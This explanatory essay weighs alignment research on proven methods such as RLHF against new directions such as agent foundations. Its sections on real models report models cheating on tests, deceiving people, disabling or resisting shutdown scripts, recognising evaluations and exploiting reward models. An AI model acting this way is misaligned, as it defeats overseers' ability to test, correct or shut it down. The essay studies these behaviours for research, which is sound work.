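# Proven methods and new directions: how alignment research should divide its effort

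## The choice between proven methods and new directions

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The field divides its limited people, money and computing power between improving techniques that already work on today's models and pursuing ideas that will probably fail but could matter more if they succeed. Researchers disagree about the right split, partly because the systems they worry about most, far more capable than any in use now, do not exist yet, so nobody can check directly which work will help.

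*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, gives a common definition of alignment that covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. It adds that scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. In practice, then, most current work aims at behaviour alone.

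Alignment research has limited people, computing power and time. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* reports that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. Some experiments require enough computing power to train a large model from scratch. The review also collects forecasts from company leaders, and those at three of the five companies expect AI research to be fully automated sometime between mid-2027 and 2035. More funding can add researchers and computers but very little time, and if those leaders are right, a theory that needs twenty years is a poor use of resources.

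### Exploration and exploitation

The standard terms for this choice, exploration and exploitation, are neutral and come from the study of organisations. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, contrasted "the exploration of new possibilities" with "the exploitation of old certainties". Exploration includes search, experiment, risk and discovery, while exploitation includes refinement, efficiency and execution. In research, exploitation means putting effort into the option that looks best on present evidence, and exploration means putting effort into a less known option, partly to learn how good it is.

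Take a commuter who has started a new job and found a road that gets her there in forty minutes. There is another road over the hills. Trying it may make her late one morning, but if it turns out ten minutes faster she gains those minutes on every later trip. With five years in the job ahead of her the trial is cheap, and in her last week it is pointless. There is a subtler trap as well. Each day on the familiar road teaches her its lanes and traffic lights, so her first clumsy attempt at the hill road will make it look worse than it is. (Mathematicians study such choices as bandit problems, in which one learns what an option pays only by trying it.)

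March thought that an organisation that only explores ends up with "too many undeveloped new ideas and too little distinctive competence", while one that only exploits settles into a tolerable routine and never finds a better one.

Of the two failures, too much exploitation is the more likely. Exploitation gives quick and clear feedback, while the returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later, and often go to someone other than the people who took the risk. An organisation that learns from its own experience will therefore tend to favour exploitation. As it practises, it becomes more competent and gets more rewards, which lead it to practise more. In March's account, an organisation can become so good at an inferior activity that it drops a superior one in which it has little experience.

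March supported this with argument and simulation, not data on real firms, and alignment research has not necessarily drifted the same way. But the conditions March describes are easy to recognise in alignment research. Someone who improves a training method at an AI company can measure the result on the next model, while someone developing a theory of systems that do not exist yet may wait years for any sign that it is right.

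### Four kinds of alignment work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward answers that people rate highly. In the procedure described in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their picks, and the first model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. Anthropic's June 2026 technical report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 still lists "preference selection" by paid workers among the ways the company improves its models. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists several weaknesses of RLHF, including the familiar one that a model can learn to exploit the reward model's blind spots instead of giving better answers.

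Scalable oversight is a family of methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Researchers have made progress in limited settings, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

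Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, such as whether a pattern of internal activity corresponds to deception. Some developers now use it to supplement their safety tests. But Casper and Mindermann consider it unclear how often the newer techniques beat simpler ones, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) treats it as an open question whether findings from one model hold for models of other designs and sizes.

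Agent foundations is mathematical work on what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an idealised agent. One of its questions, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on *agent foundations*, is how a mind can reason about a world too large for it to consider in full. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the work as reading mathematics, pacing and trying to prove theorems, with no experiments.

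Most work of the first three kinds is what researchers call prosaic alignment, which assumes AI built with roughly today's machine-learning methods. RLHF is the clearest case of a proven method. Agent foundations is a new direction with a high chance of failure and possibly large benefits. Scalable oversight and interpretability fall somewhere between the two, depending on the technique.

### What "proven" can mean

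In this debate, a proven method is one that researchers have shown to work on current models. Most ideas never get that far. But people care about how future models will behave, and researchers can't test that directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can safely put a very advanced AI where it could do serious harm and then watch whether it does. Researchers use proxies instead, such as running honesty tests, probing a network's internal activity, or studying small models that they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge how far the results apply to future models.

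Researchers who work on making AI more capable can usually measure directly whether a method works. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. Alignment researchers have to infer how well a method will work in the situation they care about from tests in a different one.

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argues that how much we can infer about future AI from present AI depends on how similar they are. If the underlying algorithms are similar, some safety problems will recur in a more severe form, and solutions should transfer "to some degree". For example, a system that learns from rewards will still find ways to game them, but the ways will be cleverer. Krakovna adds that similarity is not strictly necessary, because tests on present systems can teach general lessons about quite different ones.

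Boaz Barak of OpenAI writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have grown more capable. Barak thinks this has continued even past the point where people could reliably supervise the models at scale, because developers can use models to monitor other models. The graphs illustrate Barak's impressions and are not measurements. Barak adds that the good news holds only while models do not scheme, that is, pursue hidden aims while pretending to cooperate.

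Relying on a method's good record has two problems. First, models can now often tell when someone is testing them, which Casper and Mindermann warn makes test results less trustworthy. Second, in most sciences a wrong conclusion comes to light when later experiments fail, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe version of this process, since the error could be exposed by the release of a misaligned system.

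Some methods are more proven than others. A method that has worked on several generations of models deserves more trust than one that worked once on a small model. Even the better-tested method may depend on a condition that the next generation no longer meets, without anyone noticing. RLHF, for example, relies on raters who can tell which of two answers is better. When raters can't judge the answers, past success is weak evidence of what the training will reward.

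### Three distinctions that people run together

People arguing about research priorities often conflate three contrasts. Proven versus novel is about how much evidence supports a method. Empirical versus theoretical is about whether researchers work by experiment or by reasoning from first principles. Near-term versus long-term is about which systems and harms they have in mind. Plenty of research doesn't fit a simple division between proven, empirical, near-term work and novel, theoretical, long-term work.

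Inoculation prompting, one of the outputs Arb Research collected for 2025, was both novel and empirical when it appeared. Researchers instruct the model to misbehave in some mild way during training, to keep a small lapse from spreading into a general inclination to behave badly. The idea is odd, but researchers have tested it on existing models. Agent foundations is older, since Krakovna was already discussing such work in 2017, but it is still a novel bet because its payoff is unproven.

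Experiments on existing models can also address questions about the distant future. In weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers use a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising future systems cleverer than themselves.

Some present problems also lack proven solutions. Casper and Mindermann cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. They say the standard defence, training models on examples of such attacks, is flawed. Someone who pursues an entirely new defence is doing novel work on a near-term problem.

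The contrast about time causes the most confusion of the three. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that AI ethics researchers conflated four things when they used the terms "near-term" and "long-term": how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. They give an example of the harm this does. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon.

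Two people can favour funding the same theoretical alignment project on opposite forecasts. One may think powerful AI is distant, so there is time to do the mathematics properly, while the other thinks it is close and present methods are sure to fail.

### One researcher, one funder, one field

March noted that the problem of balancing new directions against proven methods recurs for the individual, the organisation and the wider social system, and that the balance that suits one may not suit another. A single researcher can hardly do both at once, but can do one and then the other. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) looked for bursts of high-impact work in the careers of 20,040 scientists, along with artists and film directors. Among the scientists, a burst was about 19% more likely than the baseline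 to begin after a spell of varied topics followed by a narrow focus. It was less likely than the baseline to begin after exploring without then focusing, or focusing without having explored. This is a correlation, and the study measures scientists' impact by citations, which are a doubtful guide to whether work makes AI safer.

A funder can back several agendas at once, where an agenda is a research direction with its own problem, method and account of how success would help. A field can be diverse even if each person in it does one thing, but it can lose that diversity through choices that are sensible for each person, as one of March's simulations shows. Fifty members of an organisation learn from its shared beliefs, which are updated by copying the members who know more. Members gain at first by adopting the shared view quickly. But the organisation can learn only from people who still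 disagree with it, so when everyone conforms fast it ends up knowing less. The best results come when the organisation learns quickly from members who are slow to conform.

Anyone deciding where the next researcher or grant should go also needs to distinguish an agenda's average value from its marginal value. The average value is the agenda's total benefit divided by the number of people working on it, while the marginal value is what one more person would add. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff work on adjusting models by optimising their output, a group of methods that includes RLHF. Even if this is the most useful work in the field, the next person to join might add little because others have already taken the best projects.

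Krakovna judges a research agenda by what it adds to existing work, and considers it worth having if it covers a reasonable assumption that the others leave out. Krakovna defended the controversial theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. But a small agenda does not always deserve the next researcher. Some ideas are neglected because they are bad. Others may need many people before they produce anything, and Altair hopes for as many researchers in agent foundations as there once were nuclear physicists.

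### Where the three views part

One camp wants most effort to go into improving methods that already work. Barak does not believe that alignment is missing a single clever idea, and wants repeated experiments to find ways of turning more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to instructions. A second camp wants much more effort on new directions because it expects present methods to fail when the stakes are highest. Altair, for example, considers agent foundations necessary for a good future. A third camp wants a deliberately varied portfolio, meaning the set of agendas that a field or funder supports, judged together. Krakovna argues that at least some teams are more likely to be right if they work from different assumptions.

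The camps overlap, because Altair also wants many other kinds of safety work to continue, and anyone who favours spreading effort still has to decide how much each kind of work should get. Bowkis and colleagues class that decision as a research task with no clear standard of success, on which people make systematic errors of judgement.

Much of the disagreement is about whether methods that work on today's models will also work on much stronger ones. The rest is about how often novel work succeeds, whether researchers left to themselves crowd into the same few topics, and whether funders can tell promising long shots from hopeless ones. The answers may also depend on how soon much more capable AI arrives and how much of the research AI can do by then.

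## The case for improving methods that already work

The case for putting most effort into existing methods began with a guess about how people would build powerful AI. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI the following year, considered what he called prosaic AGI, a machine that can do what humans do and is built with known methods. He put the chance of this at more than 10%. If it happened, no later discovery would change the problem, and researchers already knew roughly what the system would look like, so they could start on aligning it.

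Christiano argued that alignment researchers can do useful work before anyone knows the details of powerful AI, even if those details matter. Suppose the right alignment method depends entirely on some unknown detail, such as the large-scale design of the network, and the most likely design has a one in four chance of being the one used. Someone who works on that design now has a one in four chance of doing useful work. Knowing the design in advance would make the work at most four times as productive, which is a real gain but not a reason to wait. Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work would be worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI came within fifteen years as if it came later, and he thought prosaic AGI was most likely if powerful AI came early.

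Some researchers believed that nobody could align such a system without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano thought this would be hard to establish, since it would require ruling out every possible approach. Good evidence for it would be useful, because it would show that people had to rely on agreements to restrain AI instead.

Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, is a severe critic of the school that grew out of this argument, but he grants in *What just happened?* (2026) that the forecast has held up well. He objects that even if AI comes from known methods, those methods may not be able to align it. Aligning an ordinary neural network might require a theory of what goals are. There was also no proven method to improve in 2016, and Christiano himself said that no approach was ready to turn into code. The rest of the case comes from what researchers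 learned once they had capable models to work on.

### Learning from real models

Experiments on real models show researchers where they are wrong. *Alignment is not solved* (2026), by Jan Leike of Anthropic, gives an example. By early 2025 AI companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Some of the resulting models cheated on programming tests or deceived people, and Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, which he now says "didn't age well". Anthropic measures such behaviour with automated audits. One AI agent puts the model into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave, and another model grades what happens. On this measure, which Leike calls very imperfect but the best there is, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May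 and November 2025. The fixes were simple, mostly new training examples and prompts.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, argues that most fields progress by solving real problems one at a time, and that people learn more by building and studying RLHF than by arguing about how it will eventually fail. The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, in a reply to Ngo's essay, adds that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had worked, they could not have known whether the debating helped or whether the success came entirely from the human ratings, which RLHF also uses.

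### Many small reductions in risk

The case for improving existing methods doesn't depend on any one method being perfect. According to a 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, developers will probably "muddle through" without a deep understanding of their systems, and a good outcome is still likely, assuming they can detect serious misalignment.

Suppose a company has five safeguards, each of which misses half of the dangerous failures that reach it. If their misses are independent, one failure in thirty-two gets past all five, but if they all miss the same failures, half get through. The argument therefore depends on the safeguards having different weaknesses, and the worst case would be a model clever enough to look for a weakness they share.

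When the stakes are this high, even partial progress is valuable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that the researcher David Dalrymple finds current models better aligned than he expected but still puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 5% or more. Even at 5%, cutting the risk by a tenth would lower the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. And if each generation of models helps researchers make the next one safe, as the Anthropic team leader hopes, it matters that current models be slightly better at that work and slightly less inclined to sabotage it. Critics doubt that small improvements can ever add up to safety in a system much smarter than people.

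### Methods that developers will use

A safety method only helps if developers use it. Christiano worried in 2016 that if safety meant handicapping AI systems, any company could gain an advantage by skimping on safety, and a few that did so might overtake the careful majority. Improvements to ordinary training largely avoid this problem because they fit into what companies already do and often make the product better.

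Complexity is a barrier too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, observes that each added layer of a method brings another setting to tune, more code and more places for bugs, and that people will not use a tool that is too complicated. This counts in favour of Leike's simple fixes, though it does not show that they will be enough. Even after an elegant theory is proved right, it must still lead to a method simple enough for people to use.

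### Good enough to help with the rest

Leike's best-known argument is that today's researchers may not have to solve the whole alignment problem. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), he proposed the more modest goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human researchers, because it would work faster and try many things at once. It would not have to be perfectly aligned either. It could work without access to the open internet and even withhold some of what it knew, as long as it sometimes told people something useful. People would check its work, and Leike thinks that judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it. He asks what the best of a million machine-written alignment ideas would look like. If people could not recognise a good proposal even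 with AI help, they could not adopt good proposals from human researchers either.

The idea caught on. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* described something close to it as the AI companies' best guess at a plan. They would take methods like RLHF as far as they will go, then have minimally aligned AI help with the research. In 2023 Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the idea gave researchers an approach "that we can actually iterate on".

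By January 2026 Leike thought an automated researcher was close. Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing almost all of the research code, running audits and doing most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike says the remaining task is to build a model that is as good at alignment research as its makers and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He expects to be able to check such a model, because his team can read and understand human-level alignment research.

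The argument is weakest where it relies on people to check the research. A commenter on the 2022 proposal objected that selecting ideas that look promising to a reviewer also selects ideas that fool the reviewer. Leike admits that his team made little headway in 2025 on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear measure of success. He answers that researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment, and *Can we safely automate alignment research?* likewise puts most hope in work that experiments or formal methods can check. Leike also describes all work so far as alignment "on easy mode", since people can still understand what the models produce. At most, then, his argument shows that the field can build an assistant about as capable as its makers, which would still have to solve the problem they could not solve.

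### A distant goal, a proxy task and the simplest method

Researchers who get feedback from real models still have to choose what to measure, because the options are endless and most of them do not matter. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has the most developed account of how to choose. The team once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but changed course after disappointing progress. It now starts from what it calls a North Star, a goal that would clearly help the arrival of very capable AI go well. Since that goal usually concerns future models, the researchers pick a proxy task that they can measure on current models and that should track progress toward the goal. They judge a proxy by whether success on it would convince them that they had come closer to the goal.

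As a proxy for finding hidden aims in a future AI, one group of researchers can train a model to have a secret aim, and a second group can try to discover it without being told what it is. The team behind one such exercise notes that the investigators had a dataset that included some of the suspicious documents used in training, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search. It is unclear whether these solutions would work on a real case. The team still thinks people learned something from the exercise.

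Once the researchers have chosen a task, they try the easiest method first and invent a new one only when the easy ones fail. They followed this rule when they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, which looks like self-preservation. The model was solving maths problems on a computer and had been told that it would shut down when it asked for the next problem. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which took far less work than examining the network's internal activity would have, and found that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. In later tests by another group, some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

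Researchers in this scheme may follow an interesting thread for a set period (the team aims for two weeks), but must then find an objective test of what they have learned or move on. The team accepts the complaint that this might trade breakthroughs for quick wins ("We think this might be true!"). It wants some of the field to do open-ended science, but believes that researchers already drift toward such work because they enjoy it, so the next researcher should probably choose more focused work. This argument depends on how many researchers already do the more ambitious work, which the team admits it finds hard to judge.

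### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 scenarios where it could do something unethical and get away with it, such as deleting incriminating files while nobody was keeping logs. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model misbehaved in none of them, whereas the previous model, Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11%. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked like a test.

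To find out whether this mattered, Anthropic's researchers used a technique called steering. They recorded the network's internal activity on the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario" and again with "real" in place of "fictional". The difference gave them a direction that roughly represented fictionality, and they pushed the model's activity the opposite way while it worked through the scenarios. They did this with fourteen such directions, some from pairs of prompts and some from sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many parts in the hope that each has a meaning. All fourteen made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9% of scenarios. Ten random directions of similar strength caused no misbehaviour, so it is unlikely that steering caused the misbehaviour merely by disrupting the model's activity.

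Google DeepMind's conclusion that the original tests "weren't measuring alignment; they were measuring evaluation awareness" is too strong. The 8% is the highest figure from several attempts, and most of the directions produced between zero and 5%. Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent on a test about sabotaging research, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4, and misbehaviour stayed at zero on a test about financial crime. Anthropic thinks the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also really improved. It could not rule out that some of the directions encoded a little misalignment as well as the sense of being in a test.

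Still, the example supports working on real models. Researchers had speculated for years that an AI might behave well only when it noticed a test, but they could do little about it until a model plainly did so. Then a direction taken from a single pair of prompts worked as well as anything from the far more elaborate autoencoders. But the example fits the recipe less neatly than it seems, because the work didn't start with a proxy task. By Google DeepMind's own account, it began when somebody at Anthropic, with early access to a new model, wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use.

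### When the proxy drifts from the goal

The scenarios that Sonnet 4.5 passed were a proxy, and they had stopped tracking what people cared about. This is the standard danger with any such measure, because optimizing a score hard enough makes it stop reflecting what it was meant to measure. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write that they should lie. It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss any model that deceived people more carefully.

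The team replies that researchers should keep looking for flaws in their own proxies, by asking how a method could succeed on the proxy without progress toward the goal and by testing in new settings. When a proxy fails, they should drop it and use the goal to find a better one. Where no decent proxy exists yet, the team thinks it is usually best to wait for models that provide one. Anthropic dropped a proxy in October 2025. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said it did not publish full results from a set of tests for blackmail and similar acts on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model, like Sonnet 4.5, had recognised the tests so often that Anthropic did not trust them to show how it would really behave.

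Leike reports that misbehaviour of this kind fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there, but a score of zero is weak evidence when models recognise the tests. His evidence from a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, is stronger. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that was making the model suspicious of tests, and the finished model was both less suspicious and less misaligned. If the good scores had come only from spotting tests, one would expect removing the dataset to make them worse.

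So researchers can repair a proxy when they can see it drifting. Sonnet 4.5 made that easy by saying when it suspected a test. But in at least one scenario the model behaved well without mentioning a test, then misbehaved under steering, which suggests it may sometimes have recognised tests without saying so. With more capable models, people may lose other warning signs too. Leike compares working on systems that people no longer understand to improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust", a comparison that supports the critics of proven methods.

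### Making AI safer and making it faster

People will pay for a model that does what they want. Ngo argues that alignment researchers, by working on usable methods, did much to speed up the technology they were worried about. OpenAI's safety researchers first used RLHF to teach simple behaviours in toy environments. They then applied it to language models, which led to InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, and then to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. Alignment researchers at DeepMind built a similar system, Sparrow, and Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, later said that a real chatbot needed RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general-purpose assistant as alignment work. Ngo thinks that someone who cared only about capability would have done very little of the work in OpenAI's papers differently.

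Christiano stands by his work on RLHF. When he began, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it could work, because more ambitious methods such as debate need the same techniques. He argues that others would have developed RLHF eventually, and that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well when ChatGPT appeared. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

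He also thinks that holding RLHF back would have had a downside, because later progress would have been more abrupt. People would have kept underestimating what language models could do, then quickly put in money and effort once they found out. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang.

Ngo rejects both parts of the defence. On the importance of RLHF, he points to OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a model over a hundred times larger that had only learned by imitation. He also passes on a caveat from another researcher, Beth Barnes, that the small model had been trained to please such raters, so the comparison may be biased in its favour. On overhangs, he says that people used the same argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress,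 which fails if every input speeds up.

The Anthropic team leader who replied to Ngo agrees that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect, but still defends the work. The team leader argues that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so almost any real progress on alignment, including the deep kind that Ngo favours, will help to sell AI. On this view, the fact that alignment work speeds up AI has to be weighed against its benefits. Today's models could cause a great deal of havoc but mostly do not, and they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Ngo thinks that the field owes most of this to luck. He doubts that anyone can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, so he does not claim to know that faster AI has been bad for the world. He is more confident that researchers who keep producing the opposite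 of what they intend should stop trusting this kind of calculation.

Nobody has measured the effect, and the figure of a few days is one interested party's guess. But the objection is stronger for some proven methods than for others. Few customers will pay for a way to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, whereas an automated alignment researcher could probably do ordinary AI research as well. Leike conceded in 2022 that a system very like the one he wanted might speed up AI progress more than alignment, but he argued that AI companies were likely to automate their research anyway. Christiano said much the same about RLHF. Ngo's answer applies to both. He said that many of the people who would supposedly have done the work anyway were other alignment researchers who gave the same excuse.

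## The case for new directions

Some researchers think today's alignment methods could improve every year and still leave people unprepared for the systems that matter most. People may discover a serious fault in such a system only when nobody can correct it, so these researchers want good reasons to trust the system before anyone trains it.

Resolution, a non-profit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, doubts that the experimental programmes at AI companies will give that kind of confidence. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that its founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, an alignment theory start-up. They are pursuing several theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail", and hope that success in any one would give people firmer grounds for trust in advance.

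Few people object to one such organisation. More people dispute the claim that the whole field does too little of this work and will not correct itself. The best-known argument for that claim is about careers.

### Alice, Bob and the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) says that most alignment researchers work where progress is easy to see instead of where the important problem lies. He calls this streetlighting, after an old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

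John Wentworth, who does theoretical work himself, asks the reader to imagine two newcomers with computer science degrees. Alice chooses a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check. For example, people would want an AI to tell them if it had tampered with the cameras they use to watch it. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees no way to make progress on it, and moves to another field. Bob chooses debate. He soon has some small working examples and stays because he feels he is making progress. Funders keep paying him because they can easily see his output but can hardly measure whether it improves humanity's chances.

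A field can shift toward easy problems without anyone being foolish or changing their mind about which problems matter. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between hard and easy problems, and only those with results after a year stay. If 5 of the 50 on hard problems have results, and 40 of the 50 on easy ones do, then 40 of the 45 who stay work on easy problems. March described organisations that drift toward whatever gives quick feedback, and in this example the field drifts the same way because of who stays and who leaves.

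Wentworth thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to powerful AI and needs a safety strategy. Sam consults Eliezer, who believes that alignment is very hard and that racing is incompatible with it, and Paul, whose views, read loosely, might sometimes permit racing. Sam adopts Paul's views as company policy, and the version that spreads through the company supports racing more than Paul himself does.

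Wentworth acknowledges that none of this shows that the easy problems are the wrong ones. He assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, refers doubters to other essays, and tries only to explain how it happened. Someone who thinks debate is a good bet can accept the whole story about Alice and Bob and still conclude that Bob was right.

### Turning away from the hard part

Wentworth thinks newcomers drift toward easy problems even before selection acts on them. Carol, his third character, is reading about the same problem as Alice when she notices how bad sensor tampering could be. In extreme cases nobody would ever see that anything was wrong, so researchers could not learn from their failures. She wonders whether one could do without accurate sensors, finds no starting point within a few seconds, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may excuse this by saying that a simpler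 version of the problem is still useful, or that her work will help align near-term AI, which can then solve the hard part.

The second excuse is close to Leike's plan for an automated alignment researcher. Wentworth treats it as a rationalisation, and says that if you argue someone out of one rationalisation, they will promptly find another. That makes his claim hard to test, since a researcher with a sound reason for choosing an easier problem would look just like Carol. One commenter doubted that people flinch in this way, arguing that the field rewards those who point out new difficulties.

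He proposes recruiting different people. He blames the student clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, for drawing in fairly ordinary science students who can't see how to start on the core problems. In his experience, physicists can. He thinks the work requires people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself, and he has come to think that no training course can replace years of technical study. He would also like the new recruits to form a mostly separate community, so that the existing field doesn't draw them back to its own problems.

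### Streetlighting or good judgement

In the annual reader review of older posts on LessWrong, the forum that carried the essay, one reviewer thought Wentworth's essay did more harm than good. The reviewer wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, meaning how likely the work is to make progress. If one problem matters ten times as much as another, but a researcher is a hundred times less likely to make progress on it, the less important problem is the better choice.

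That calculation assumes that solving the lesser problem is useful by itself. Wentworth is looking for bottlenecks, problems that people must solve to survive. If the greater problem is a bottleneck, solving only the lesser one saves nobody. So the two of them could agree on every probability and still disagree about what Bob should do.

The same reviewer said that Wentworth was wrong about facts anyone could check, such as the technical background of the people in MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers. Neither the reviewer nor Wentworth gives figures, but Wentworth's remedy depends on his description of who enters the field. A second reviewer disliked the armchair psychology and found "recruit smarter people to the field" an uninteresting solution. A third, more favourable reviewer praised the account of flinching but thought that people with good research taste can also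 do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the big problem directly.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, objected more broadly in the comments that most work in any field is poor, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth replied that the trouble with alignment is that the poor work is also what spreads. Gao answered that this was also true of research on making AI more capable. That field advanced even though academics long looked down on simply making models bigger and hardly anyone noticed the paper that measured how performance improves with size.

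The example also supports Wentworth, since making models bigger was an unfashionable direction that turned out to matter enormously. But it counts against his remedy, because the people who pursued it did not need a separate community. The two also found some common ground. Wentworth said that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as long as it seems to have. So his complaint, at least about interpretability, is partly that there is too little time.

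### A large space, barely searched

AE Studio, a software consultancy with about 150 staff, made a case for new directions in 2023 that doesn't accuse anyone of flinching. The company, which was moving into alignment from work on brain-computer interfaces, argued that the space of plausible approaches to alignment is vast, that researchers have properly explored only a small part of it, and that the dominant agendas may be local maxima, better than similar approaches but possibly much worse than a very different one. March had the same worry about organisations that only exploit what they already know.

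The company backed this with a simple model. If 100 neglected approaches each have an independent 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 approaches, it is over 99%.

The answer depends mostly on the 1%, which AE Studio chose as an illustration. If each approach had a 0.01% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one of the hundred was crucial would be only about 1%. The answer also depends on the approaches being independent, as the company acknowledges. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all hundred fail for some shared reason, and that otherwise each has an independent 2% chance. Each approach still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is crucial drops from 63% to 43%. The model also leaves out the effort of finding the crucial approach, which might mean pursuing all hundred far enough to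 recognise it.

AE Studio listed ten directions it thought worth trying. Several drew on the brain. One would copy into AI whatever makes people considerate of others, and the company has since tested this idea in experiments. Another would train models on signals from people's brains instead of their stated preferences. AE Studio suspected that researchers had passed over neuroscience because most of them trained in mathematics or computer science, and because they confused learning from the brain with assuming that advanced AI will resemble one. This kind of argument is useful because it gives a reason for the neglect that is unrelated to the idea's quality.

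A commenter replied that anyone assessing a new direction should also ask how likely it is to do harm. For instance, a model trained to produce a certain brain signal in a person might learn to do so without giving the person anything of value. AE Studio agreed that this was a risk and said that ordinary human feedback already has a milder form of it.

### Small steps and deep understanding

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was turning to proxy tasks, a change Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. A long argument followed between Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety.

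Ngo disliked that the team chose projects by asking how each would help, whether it suited the team's skills and whether it would be useful within about ten years. He thought such questions steer people away from important discoveries, because hardly anyone can say in advance what a great discovery will be good for. Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would do for the world, especially before he had invented it. Ngo thought a generation of safety researchers was working only on small improvements, and he wanted them to know that an earlier generation had aimed to understand intelligence itself.

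Shah replied that many people sincerely believe small improvements can greatly reduce the risk, and that nearly all progress happens that way. He gave examples such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. He said such work could be enough to prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know that beforehand.

Ngo later separated two complaints that he had run together. Some people in AI safety no longer try to make models more aligned, and work mainly to influence politicians. Others do try, but they work as engineers, and Ngo wants more of them to work as scientists, doing research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it succeeds, lets people know in advance that it has. He believes that engineering leaves too much to luck and can easily do harm, whereas agent foundations and interpretability seem reliably good, though he does not believe that everyone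 will die without more scientific research.

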